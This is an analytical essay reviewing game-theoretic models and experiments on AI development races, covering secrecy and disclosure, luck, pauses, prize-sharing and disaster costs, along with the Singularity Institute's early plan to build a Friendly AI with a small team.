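*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that players who fall behind take more risks. It reports that a player's position in the race, the opponent's behaviour and momentum from the first round all mattered. But the race was short, and the experiment dealt with private risk rather than a disaster that would hit everyone. The main findings also came from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not preregistered.

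### Can a team be ignorant of its own strength?

Armstrong and colleagues defended this assumption by pointing out that nobody in 2013 knew how hard AI was to build. That isn't enough to justify it, because teams can all share this uncertainty and still know which of them is stronger. For example, a company may not know whether AI will take five years or fifty, but it can know that it has twice as many chips as its rival.

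Each team also has a reason to measure its own capability. Suppose that, in the race with full enmity and *µ* = 1, one team does so secretly while its rival remains ignorant and chooses 0.5. The first team can raise its expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.27 by adjusting its precautions to the result. If both teams measure themselves and each expects the other to have done so, their payoffs fall to about 0.17. Both would be better off if neither took the measurement, but neither can count on the other to avoid it.

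### Letting luck into the race

In the 2013 model, the team with the best score always wins. Trager, Emery-Xu and Park, whose article appeared online in November 2023 and in print in 2024, replaced this rule with a contest in which luck also counts. Two states compete, and each still has a score equal to its capability minus its safety. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*md*))

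The parameter *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how sharply a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0, every team is equally likely to win. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

Luck matters most when two equal rivals know that they are equal. If one lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *mε*/4. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*, so the expected gain is *es* × *mε*/4. The expected loss is *ε*/2, because it would have won half the time anyway. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = 2/(*me*). If this exceeds 1, the result is total safety.

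The table assumes full enmity. It also assumes, as before, that total safety takes ten months, so a lead of 0.1 in score equals one month.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a one-month lead in score | Safety chosen by two equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.50 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.33 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.10 |
| No luck | 100% | 0 |

Rivals compete harder when they learn that their capabilities are close, and less when they learn that they are far apart, because in that case the weaker one sees little point in taking risks and the stronger one can be more careful. At *m* = 6, two equal states each choose a safety level of 0.33. If one is five months ahead in capability, it chooses 0.58 and the other chooses 0.23, and the winner's safety averages 0.48.

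Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. In the article's main example, with *µ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Adding luck quickly makes a close race safer if the rivals know they are close, because skipping a few more precautions no longer guarantees victory. Luck has less effect on states that know only their own capability. Their rival is probably well above or below them, so a little luck hardly changes their chance of winning or the precautions they take. Total ignorance remains at least as safe as private knowledge at any level of decisiveness.

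In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager wrote that openness creates no information hazard unless the race is "highly decisive". In their example, however, the hazard appears when a one-month lead in score wins only 65 percent of the time and a five-month lead wins 95 percent. Many people would say that such a race still involves a lot of luck, and the example is also a borderline case. With no luck at all, the risk under the 2013 formulas is about 49.5 percent whether capabilities are private or public, so the extra danger from openness must shrink again at very high values of *m*.

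The article also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter too, each state bears more of the danger its rival creates and benefits less from its own care. With full enmity, *µ* = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities or luck, giving both states' precautions equal weight lowers their safety from 0.5 to 0.25. In this case, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest paying more attention to the most capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with them.

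### Missiles, satellites and the bomb

Trager, Emery-Xu and Park illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 the Americans, who by then had 40 missiles, learned that the Soviets had four.

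In the 2013 model and its successor, teams with private information know the true range of capabilities their rivals might have. The Americans had a badly wrong estimate, which makes secrecy more dangerous than either model suggests. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965 and built most of them after learning that it was ahead, so ignorance can't have been the only cause of the build-up. Building more missiles is also different from skipping safety work on a new technology.

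The space race is their example of a close, public contest. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower prioritised the delayed American satellite programme, and the first American satellite reached orbit four months later. The example fits the theory, although a rushed satellite endangers far fewer people than a rushed superintelligence would.

The atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and keeping its results secret. But it had also entered the war by then, which would explain much of the change even if decisiveness had not risen.

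### Firms that can change their speed

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. A model in which each team chooses its precautions once can't represent a conditional pause like this, because no team sees whether the others have paused.

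In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any moment, from a full stop to full speed. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than a firm at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, advancing only as fast as safety research does.

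Suppose that a firm at full speed raises its own profits at a rate of 100 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 90 percent a year, and that safety research moves half as fast. Profits then grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 5 percent if both pace themselves. If being ahead of safety research carries a constant risk of disaster, the equilibria are as follows:

- **Risk below 5 percent a year:** racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing isn't. The extra growth is worth more to the firms than the risk.
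- **Risk from 5 to 50 percent:** both are equilibria. A firm does better by pacing if its rival does the same. If it slows down alone, it gives up 50 percentage points of growth, and its rival soon runs ahead of safety research anyway.
- **Risk above 50 percent:** pacing is an equilibrium, and constant racing isn't. A leader would gain by slowing down even for the short time before its rival caught up.

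Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less growth while they wait for it. If safety research moved at 80 percent of full speed, the two thresholds would fall to 2 and 20 percent. They would also be lower if the firms cared about harm to everyone else, because in the model the firms lose only their profits in a disaster. The model assumes that both firms know the true risk, but a firm that mistook a 10 percent risk for a 3 percent one would keep racing.

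### Why hidden models make slowing down harder

So far, each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that new models stay internal for a fixed time and affect profits and risk only after release. A firm that breaks away can build a lead in secret. Its rival may start racing when it finds out, but by then the lead is permanent.

In the example above, with firms that discount future profits at 12 percent a year, the longest delay at which pacing can last depends on the risk:

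| Risk of disaster when ahead of safety research | Longest delay before rivals see new work |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | None |
| 6% a year | 3.6 months |
| 8% a year | 10 months |
| 10% a year | 15 months |

Prompt disclosure therefore matters most when the danger is only slightly worse than the firms are willing to accept. Racing remains an equilibrium however short the disclosure delay is, so prompt disclosure makes a slowdown possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay by working inside the companies and tracking their unreleased models.

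More openness can also make cooperation harder for a time. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop only permanently and that notice a rival's stop after a random delay. Each firm also fears that its rival is the kind that will never stop. Two firms might agree to stop on the same day, but if each can quickly learn whether the other has stopped, each is tempted to keep going until it has proof.

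In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. If one unit of time in the model is a year, then with an average delay of three years, stopping together and racing until disaster are both equilibria. With a delay of one year, only racing is. Once the delay falls below about seven months, a firm does better to stop first and hope that its rival follows. A modest increase in openness could therefore be worse than none, though only when trust is in a certain range. If firms trust each other too little, no amount of openness will make them stop.

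### Why the models disagree

Watching a rival can make the careful-or-hasty game from the background section safer if the teams play it repeatedly. Two careful teams expect payoffs of 50 each, two hasty ones expect 40 each, and a hasty team facing a careful one expects 80. If they play once, haste gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so watching the rival makes no difference. Suppose instead that they play every month, valuing each month's payoff at 90 percent of the previous month's, and that each stays careful until it sees the other being hasty, then turns hasty too. A team that cheats gets 80 a month until its rival notices and 40 a month afterwards, instead of a steady 50. Cheating gives a higher total value only if it stays hidden for at least three months.

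In a one-shot race, learning about a rival can only change how much risk a team takes in response. In a repeated race, a team also behaves differently because it knows its rival is watching. Teams in the 2013 model learn how strong a rival is, which is fixed, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model learn whether a rival has kept to a slower pace. Real disclosures tend to reveal both, because anyone who sees a company's capability in March and again in June can work out how fast it is progressing.

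### Rivals, governments or nobody

Keeping progress secret is the best policy if the race is highly decisive, rivals are hostile, skill matters a lot and there is no hope of a joint slowdown. Rivals must also be unable to estimate one another's strength by other means. AI companies can already test one another's released models, so secrecy would hide only their latest internal work, which they would need to see to slow down together.

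Telling rivals about one's progress makes sense if luck still plays a large part or if hostility is low. It also makes sense if the companies take the danger seriously enough to prefer a joint slowdown and can react quickly when one of them breaks it. Even then, a warning about danger may make a rival speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) considers a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability and can warn the people who could defend against it. The warning gives no details of the laboratory's progress, but such discoveries are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may infer from the warning that it is falling behind.

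In Ding's numerical example, a rival speeds up after 61 percent of voluntary warnings. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they report only 18 percent of the discoveries they could warn about, compared with 28 percent for less advanced ones. If laboratories can also report confidentially to defenders, the rival speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much. The numbers are invented, but rivals do react to news of progress. Ding notes that OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

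Disclosure to a government could work like Ding's confidential channel. Under a framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June, developers would test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to an agency with the power to act on them. Anthropic had supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, but Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough and that advanced models should have to pass technical tests, as aircraft do. In Ding's model, however, compulsory publication has a drawback because advanced laboratories could no longer stay silent. Each warning would therefore be a stronger sign of progress, and in the numerical example the rival would speed up every time. Confidential reports to the agency would avoid this.

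That solution depends on an agency that can keep secrets and is willing to slow a company down. A government that sees itself in a race with another country might use the reports to decide which of its companies to help. To slow both American and Chinese developers, each government would also need to learn promptly what the other country's laboratories were doing. The Chinese government would not learn this from reports made to the US government unless the two had agreed on inspections.

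## What the winner gets, and how far ahead it must be

How much danger rivals accept in order to win depends on what they expect the winner to get. Writers on AI often call the race winner-take-all, a phrase that combines three separate claims:

- Any lead, however small, decides the race.
- The winner gains everything, and the losers gain nothing.
- The result is permanent.

A contest can have some of these features without the others. In most American states, a presidential candidate who wins by a single vote gets all the state's electors, but the candidate's party has to win them again four years later.

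In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score wins, however small its lead. The winner takes the whole prize only when enmity between the teams is at its maximum, and the result is permanent simply because the game ends when a team wins.

The prose arguments of the period make different assumptions.

| | Does a tiny lead decide the race? | Does the winner gain everything? | Is the result permanent? |
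|---|---|---|---|
| The 2013 model | Yes | Only at full enmity | Yes, because the game ends |
| Shulman and Armstrong, 2011 | No, the leader needs to be many technological generations ahead | It gains a monopoly on military power | It could be |
| Yudkowsky's extreme local takeoff, 2013 | A lead of seven days does | Yes | Yes, as a singleton |
| Hanson, 2008 to 2013 | No | No, suppliers and customers share the gains | No, others copy the leader |

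Shulman, Armstrong and Yudkowsky thought a short lead in time could win the race only because they expected an intelligence explosion to turn it into a large lead in capability. The 2013 model leaves out that step. It therefore makes a more extreme assumption than the arguments behind it about how small a winning lead can be, but a less extreme one about what the winner gets.

### Three hard cases

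If two projects double their capabilities every year and one is a day ahead, the leader is about 0.2 percent more capable, which isn't enough to dominate anyone. A legal rule can still make such a small lead decisive. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office, and Bell got the patent. No office grants a monopoly on superintelligence, so the leading project would have to use its own power to shut out its rival within a day.

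Suppose the winner's safe AI produces benefits worth 100, of which the winner keeps 60 and 40 reach the loser through trade and cheap medicine. If each team cares only about its own benefits, losing is worth two thirds as much as winning, so enmity is one third. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, a leader three months ahead would then choose a safety level of 0.9, compared with 0.3 at full enmity. Spreading the gains cuts the chance of disaster from 70 to 10 percent, even though the smallest margin still decides who wins.

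Finally, a winner may lose its position later. The Soviet Union won the race to launch a satellite, but the United States put the first people on the Moon. A team that expects rivals to overtake it has less reason to take risks for first place. But the racing also continues, and each new race brings another chance of disaster. Five races with a 10 percent risk each carry a combined risk of 41 percent, more than a single race with a 30 percent risk.

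In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the gap between firms can change. When the firms pace themselves, the follower always moves at full speed. The leader advances to a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then stops until either safety research or its rival catches up.

### Profits before the finish

A company can earn money from AI long before anyone finishes the race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds in which two players share an income of 4 in each round and the first to finish wins 10,000. A careful player pays 1 per round for precautions. A reckless player pays nothing, moves 1.5 times as fast and takes a larger share of the income, but a setback may wipe out everything it has earned. In the basic version, the setback hurts only the reckless player.

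Han and colleagues simulated 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate the best strategy.

In a race of 100 rounds, the final prize is worth 100 per round, so the income of 4 hardly matters. Two reckless players reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as two careful ones. If the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 percent, both would do better if both were careful. But a careful player wins half the prize on average against another careful player and nothing against a reckless one. A reckless player wins all of it against a careful player and half on average against another reckless one, three times as much in total. Care therefore spreads through the population only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, the players end up reckless although they would all be better off if everyone were careful.

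In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so the regular income matters far more. In the main example, with a 60 percent risk of a setback, careful players take over, as do players who start carefully and then copy their rival's last move. Han and colleagues found cases in which players were too careful, and suggested encouraging more risk in long races. That advice is hard to accept for dangerous AI, because they measured welfare by the players' average earnings, which leaves out everybody else.

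Short races are still dangerous when the players share the setback. Han and colleagues found the same thresholds in that case, and adding players widened the range of risks at which reckless play wins. AI companies already sell their models, so their situation looks like the long race. It would look more like the short one if they came to believe a huge final prize was only a few years away.

### Giving part of the prize away

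The windfall clause of Bova and colleagues requires the winner to donate some of the prize, so the winner doesn't keep all of it. Companies can sign before anyone knows who is ahead, but Bova and colleagues also considered companies that sign after learning one another's capabilities. One might expect the leader to refuse then, since it is about to win.

A company often does better by signing the clause. In the earlier example, a leader three months ahead with an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.6 if there is no clause. If both companies consider the donations 40 percent as bad as a disaster, and each promises to give away 53 percent of the prize, the follower has so little to gain from overtaking that the leader can take every precaution. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.79, and the follower's from 0.30 to 0.55.

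A leader so far ahead that it already takes every precaution has nothing to gain from the clause. Bova and colleagues also make the promise bind the winner only if every competitor has signed, so one company can stop the arrangement by refusing.

### A disaster worse than losing

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a disaster to be worse, and also makes winning probabilistic.

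Two states each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause and take every precaution. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of disaster. The more capable state is more likely to win, but not certain to. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* if there is a disaster. *W* is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1, while *C* can be arbitrarily large.

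The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give the following thresholds for two equally capable states when the uncertainty parameter is 0.1. At that value, a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82 percent of the time.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Mutual pausing is an equilibrium if *C* is at least | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
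| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 2.0 |

Both states race below the threshold in the middle column. Between the two thresholds, each prefers to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. Both thresholds are lower when the prize is smaller or luck matters more. Doubling the uncertainty parameter lowers the thresholds for *W* = 1 to 0.8 and 2.2.

A clear lead makes the stronger state more careful but can make agreement harder. Suppose *W* is 1 and one state is ahead by 0.2 in capability, which equals two months if total safety takes ten months. With *C* = 2, the leader pauses even if its rival races, because it still has a 62 percent chance of winning. The follower races, since this is its best chance to overtake. The follower would join the pause only if *C* were at least 3.6.

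Roussel and colleagues call the pause a moratorium, but in their model a state that pauses can still win. If both states pause, one of them eventually gets a perfectly safe superintelligence. Such a pause is closer to slow and careful development than to a ban. A government that expected a ban to leave everyone without superintelligence would gain less from one than the model assumes.

They also argue that governments now see a disaster as worse than they used to. Their evidence includes a 2023 poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety from the same year. But a poll doesn't show what a government would give up to avoid the danger, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

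### When a worse disaster doesn't slow the race

The economist David Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the cost of a disaster. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players who are almost ready to deploy an AGI. Whoever deploys first pays a cost *I* and, if the AGI is safe, gets most of its value *V*. The follower gets a share *S*. If the AGI isn't safe, both suffer a loss *D*. With π as the probability that it is safe, their expected payoffs are:

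Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from a disaster is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect whether a player would rather lead or follow. Suppose *I* is 1, *D* is 20, the AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the follower gets no share. Leading is better than following when *V* is above 1.25, but deploying has a positive expected value only when *V* is above 6.25. Between these values, each player deploys even though it expects to lose, and Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If *D* rises to 100, the lower limit stays at 1.25 while the upper one rises to 26.25, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

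Sharing the prize can close the gap between the point at which players rush to deploy and the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile. With *D* = 20, giving the follower a 44 percent share raises the first point to 11.25, which equals the second. Tan also suggests making developers post money that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. Closing the gap completely would require a deposit of twice the cost of the disaster, and Tan accepts that nobody could pay that for a global catastrophe.

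A player that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has an even stronger motive to deploy first. If it believes its own AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 70 percent, then with *D* = 20 it would rather deploy first even if the AGI were worth nothing.

All this assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan compares leading only with following, not with both sides holding back and avoiding the risk of disaster. *D* would matter a great deal in the second comparison. Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, whose model Tan discusses, found that mutual restraint can be stable if the cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model covers the decision before a race begins, whereas his covers a race already under way. That is a fair distinction, but two governments can still negotiate during a race, and his model doesn't include that option.

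### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Rival laboratories could hurry even without a prize for being first, because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate this effect from the effect of competing for the prize.

The model follows three laboratories through a takeoff period, from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. At the end, one winner gets half of the total value, and the survivors share the other half equally. A one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a laboratory a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning.

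| Case | Computing spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A head start counts twice as much | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| A head start counts half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| A head start counts for nothing | 0.3% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the pace for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

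In Gan's model, the pressure to hurry depends on the size of the winner's prize multiplied by how much a head start counts. Cutting the prize from half of the total value to a quarter therefore has the same effect as making a head start count half as much. A huge prize that depends little on timing can cause the same hurry as a modest prize that depends on it heavily.

The share of the extra risk that comes from the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory first has to count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Gan averages the two shares to get 65 percent. If the racing laboratories have a 25 percent chance of disaster instead of 75, the average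 falls to 44 percent, and the contest is no longer the larger cause.

These results describe an invented scenario. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the value of a head start so that racing laboratories would devote half their computing to capabilities, so a strong contest was partly built in. With a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no value of a head start leads them to devote that much.

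The comparisons between policies are more useful than the percentages. If only one laboratory adopts the slow pace, the risk falls only to 57 percent, because its rivals still use 35 percent of their computing for capabilities. Gan also expects little slowing from the White House Accord. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would still be 54 percent in a race, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited the pace.

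More competitors make the race faster in Gan's model. Two laboratories spend 11 percent of their computing on capabilities and run a 53 percent risk, while four or five spend as much as they can and run an 81 percent risk. Each new laboratory brings its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) divided a fixed pool of resources among more firms. According to Gan, they also found that fragmentation shifts resources towards speed. If each additional laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

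### People and language models in the same race

Models of this kind rest on assumptions about how players behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested about 340 people, playing in pairs, on a game derived from Han and colleagues' race model.

In each round, both players chose the safe or the unsafe option without seeing the other's choice. The safe option moved a player forward one step and the unsafe option one and a half. The unsafe option also paid more at once:

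| Own choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending at the end of each round. The player in front won 100 points, and tied players split them. The winner could then lose everything, with a probability that depended on how often they had chosen the unsafe option. For a player who always chose it, the probability was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

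The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either, but their rivals' behaviour did. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen the unsafe option in the previous round. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests, because the direct effect of a player's position was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

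The rules help explain why even a 90 percent risk didn't deter people. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always choose the safe option tie and get 59 points each. If the rival doesn't respond, a player who makes one unsafe choice finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with only a 10 percent risk of losing it. That player's expected score is about 99. When the smallest lead wins the whole prize, people will be tempted to take some risk at almost any level of danger.

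Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73 to 83 percent for three Gemini models.

Each model's play also varied less than the human group's. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven typical patterns of play, and the human group showed all eleven. Every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of these patterns, and 95 percent of the games by GPT-5-nano fell into three. Simulating a race with many copies of one model would therefore miss most of the variety in human behaviour.

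A model can also play without understanding the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. Giving it the arithmetic for each round raised its rate of unsafe choices from 52 to 61 percent. The seven models in the main comparison did not take this test, so their rates of unsafe choices are poor evidence of how much they value safety.

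In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20 percent of the time when it was in front and 33 percent when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, the model chose the unsafe option more often in front (63 percent) than in last place (50 percent).

Laboratory games are good for testing assumptions about behaviour. An evolutionary model based on the same race predicted that unsafe choices would fall from 98 percent to 2 percent as the maximum risk rose from 60 to 90 percent, but people did not behave this way. The researchers could match the human results only by assuming that players had a weak tendency to copy successful strategies and often changed strategy at random. The games can't show how often a real company would skip precautions, because the volunteers didn't answer to a board, a safety team or a government.

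### Is racing a prisoner's dilemma?

Supporters of a race to AGI often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma: each player does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that this gets the payoffs wrong, and they correct them in two steps. The payoff numbers only rank the outcomes by a state's preference.

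| Version | Neither races | A state races alone | A state is left behind | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With doubts about the prize | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first correction reflects several dangers that a race makes worse, including misuse of AI, preventive war and a gradual loss of human control. Technical alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, would not remove these dangers. A race also makes safety research less useful, because finding out that a system is dangerous helps little if nobody can stop without falling behind.

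The second correction is that a state might need a large lead to dominate its rivals. Very advanced AI might easily dominate a rival with only today's systems, but not one a single step behind. If AI progressed through numbered levels, a state might need to reach level 30 while its rival was still at level 15. A rival could prevent such a gap by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres. An intelligence explosion could open the gap quickly, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would win the prize.

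Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy with the final set of numbers. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant. Against a rival that holds back, a state gets 3 whether or not it races. Against a rival that races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Any doubt about the rival therefore makes racing the better choice. Restraint can survive some distrust only if racing alone is worse than mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth 2.5, a state should hold back as long as it thought the chance of its rival racing was below one third.

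Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have some grounds for a lower number, since they note that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. They also argue that a country that races convinces others that they must race too, while one that holds back can still use diplomacy or deterrence. In 2025, they denied that a race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries.

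Someone who thinks winning brings lasting control over everyone else can reject the second correction. Racing while the rival holds back is then worth at least 4, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. In that case, supporters of racing can say that holding back removes little of the danger and gives up the whole prize, much as in Tan's model.

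This reply holds only if the prize is large and a small lead is enough to win it. If only a big lead in capability brings control, a state can protect itself by staying close behind, which is easier than finishing first and gives it less reason to skip precautions. Staying close is enough only if a follower has time to react before a lead of weeks becomes a lead of many generations of AI. So people who expect an intelligence explosion to take days will still want to be first, while those who expect it to take years have much less reason to hurry.

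## The plan for a small, careful team to finish first

If one project is going to win everything, an obvious strategy is to make sure it is a careful one. For years, people at the Singularity Institute hoped to run that project themselves. A few exceptionally able people would work out how to build a Friendly AI and end the race by completing it before anyone else completed a dangerous one.

The plan made most sense if there could be only one winner. In 2013 Yudkowsky contrasted this with a world where a million AIs shared power and only one of them was Friendly. People would still get about a millionth of the universe, which is a great deal, and each further Friendly AI would add to it. In a winner-take-all race, only the winner's goals would affect the outcome. Yudkowsky saw little point in making the leading project 1 percent better at friendliness than the runner-up, because the result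 would still be a disaster if the project wasn't good enough.

### Research first, or build?

Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, originally meant to build advanced AI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote before the institute existed, he considered starting an AI industry. In a note from after July 2000, he called much of that plan obsolete. The institute now expected "a private research team" to design a seed AI, an initial AI that could improve itself, and it did not plan to make the work open source.

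By 2011 the Singularity Institute was putting research before building an AI. Its *Research Areas* (2011) put theory in a first phase and left most of the design and implementation to a second. Its strategic plan of August 2011 didn't mention building an AI. The plan's first aim was to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, and the institute proposed to look for researchers at universities and mathematics olympiads. With another $500,000 a year, it would have hired two of them full-time. But a few months earlier, its staff had told Karnofsky that they hoped to assemble a team to build a Friendly AI one day.

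Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director soon afterwards, was more explicit. In *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012), he described working towards "hosting a Friendly AI development team" as a key part of the institute's strategy. He did not think it obvious that the institute should host one, but argued that the people it recruited would be useful either way. In a paper the same year, he and Salamon wrote more generally that they wanted safety research to outpace capability research, so that the first superhuman AI would be safe, whoever built it.

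In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed their strategy with three critics: Karnofsky, the computer science student Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford. Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem, so the mission was to "just go do it" (MIRI 2013). He said the successful project would need far more concern for safety than any AI project then showed, but it didn't have to be "in MIRI's basement".

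Muehlhauser was less sure that MIRI should ever build an AI. In a reply to the previous year's post *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, he wrote that MIRI was still years away from recruiting such a team. He thought a non-profit had only a slim chance of building a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI. He agreed that MIRI should do the research next, but for other reasons, such as what it might reveal about the difficulty of the problem.

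### Why not hand the answer to someone else?

Yudkowsky doubted that publishing a solution to the safety problem would be enough. He had little hope of approaching "a random AGI project" thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, and making its AI safe by handing over a set of results. He guessed that specifying the AI's values correctly would be 10 percent of the work. The other 90 percent would be designing the rest of the AI so that those values survived when it rewrote itself, and nobody could add that design to an AI that another group had already built.

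Steinhardt thought that the more safety research people had done, the later in a project they could apply it. Building safety in from the beginning would require the least research, but persuading developers to do it would take much more effort. Amodei suspected that an AI too crude to be safe might also be too crude to work, so many dangerous designs would fail early. Yudkowsky answered that an AI has to work to be safe, but can work without being safe.

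Developers now do much of what Yudkowsky thought hopeless. They teach a model to behave well mostly after its main training, which is closer to Steinhardt's view. This later training makes models far more useful and better behaved, but it falls far short of the near-certainty Yudkowsky wanted. He also expected the hardest problems to appear only when an AI became superintelligent, and nobody has tested these methods on one.

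### Talent against hardware

A small team could finish first only if good ideas mattered more than money and the number of people. Yudkowsky thought that science gained remarkably little from adding scientists. He observed that a ten-person startup often seems about as innovative as a company of ten thousand. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a 62-move game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move.

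The chess game is weak evidence that a small team could beat a larger group. Kasparov was reading his opponents' discussion forum, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, and the crowd played far better than its strongest members could have alone. People in a laboratory also divide up the work instead of voting on each step. Hanson's view that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community is another reason to doubt that a small team would finish first.

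Yudkowsky remarked that a careful project would need the smartest researchers if better algorithms brought the largest gains, or the most computing power if hardware mattered more. He expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware".

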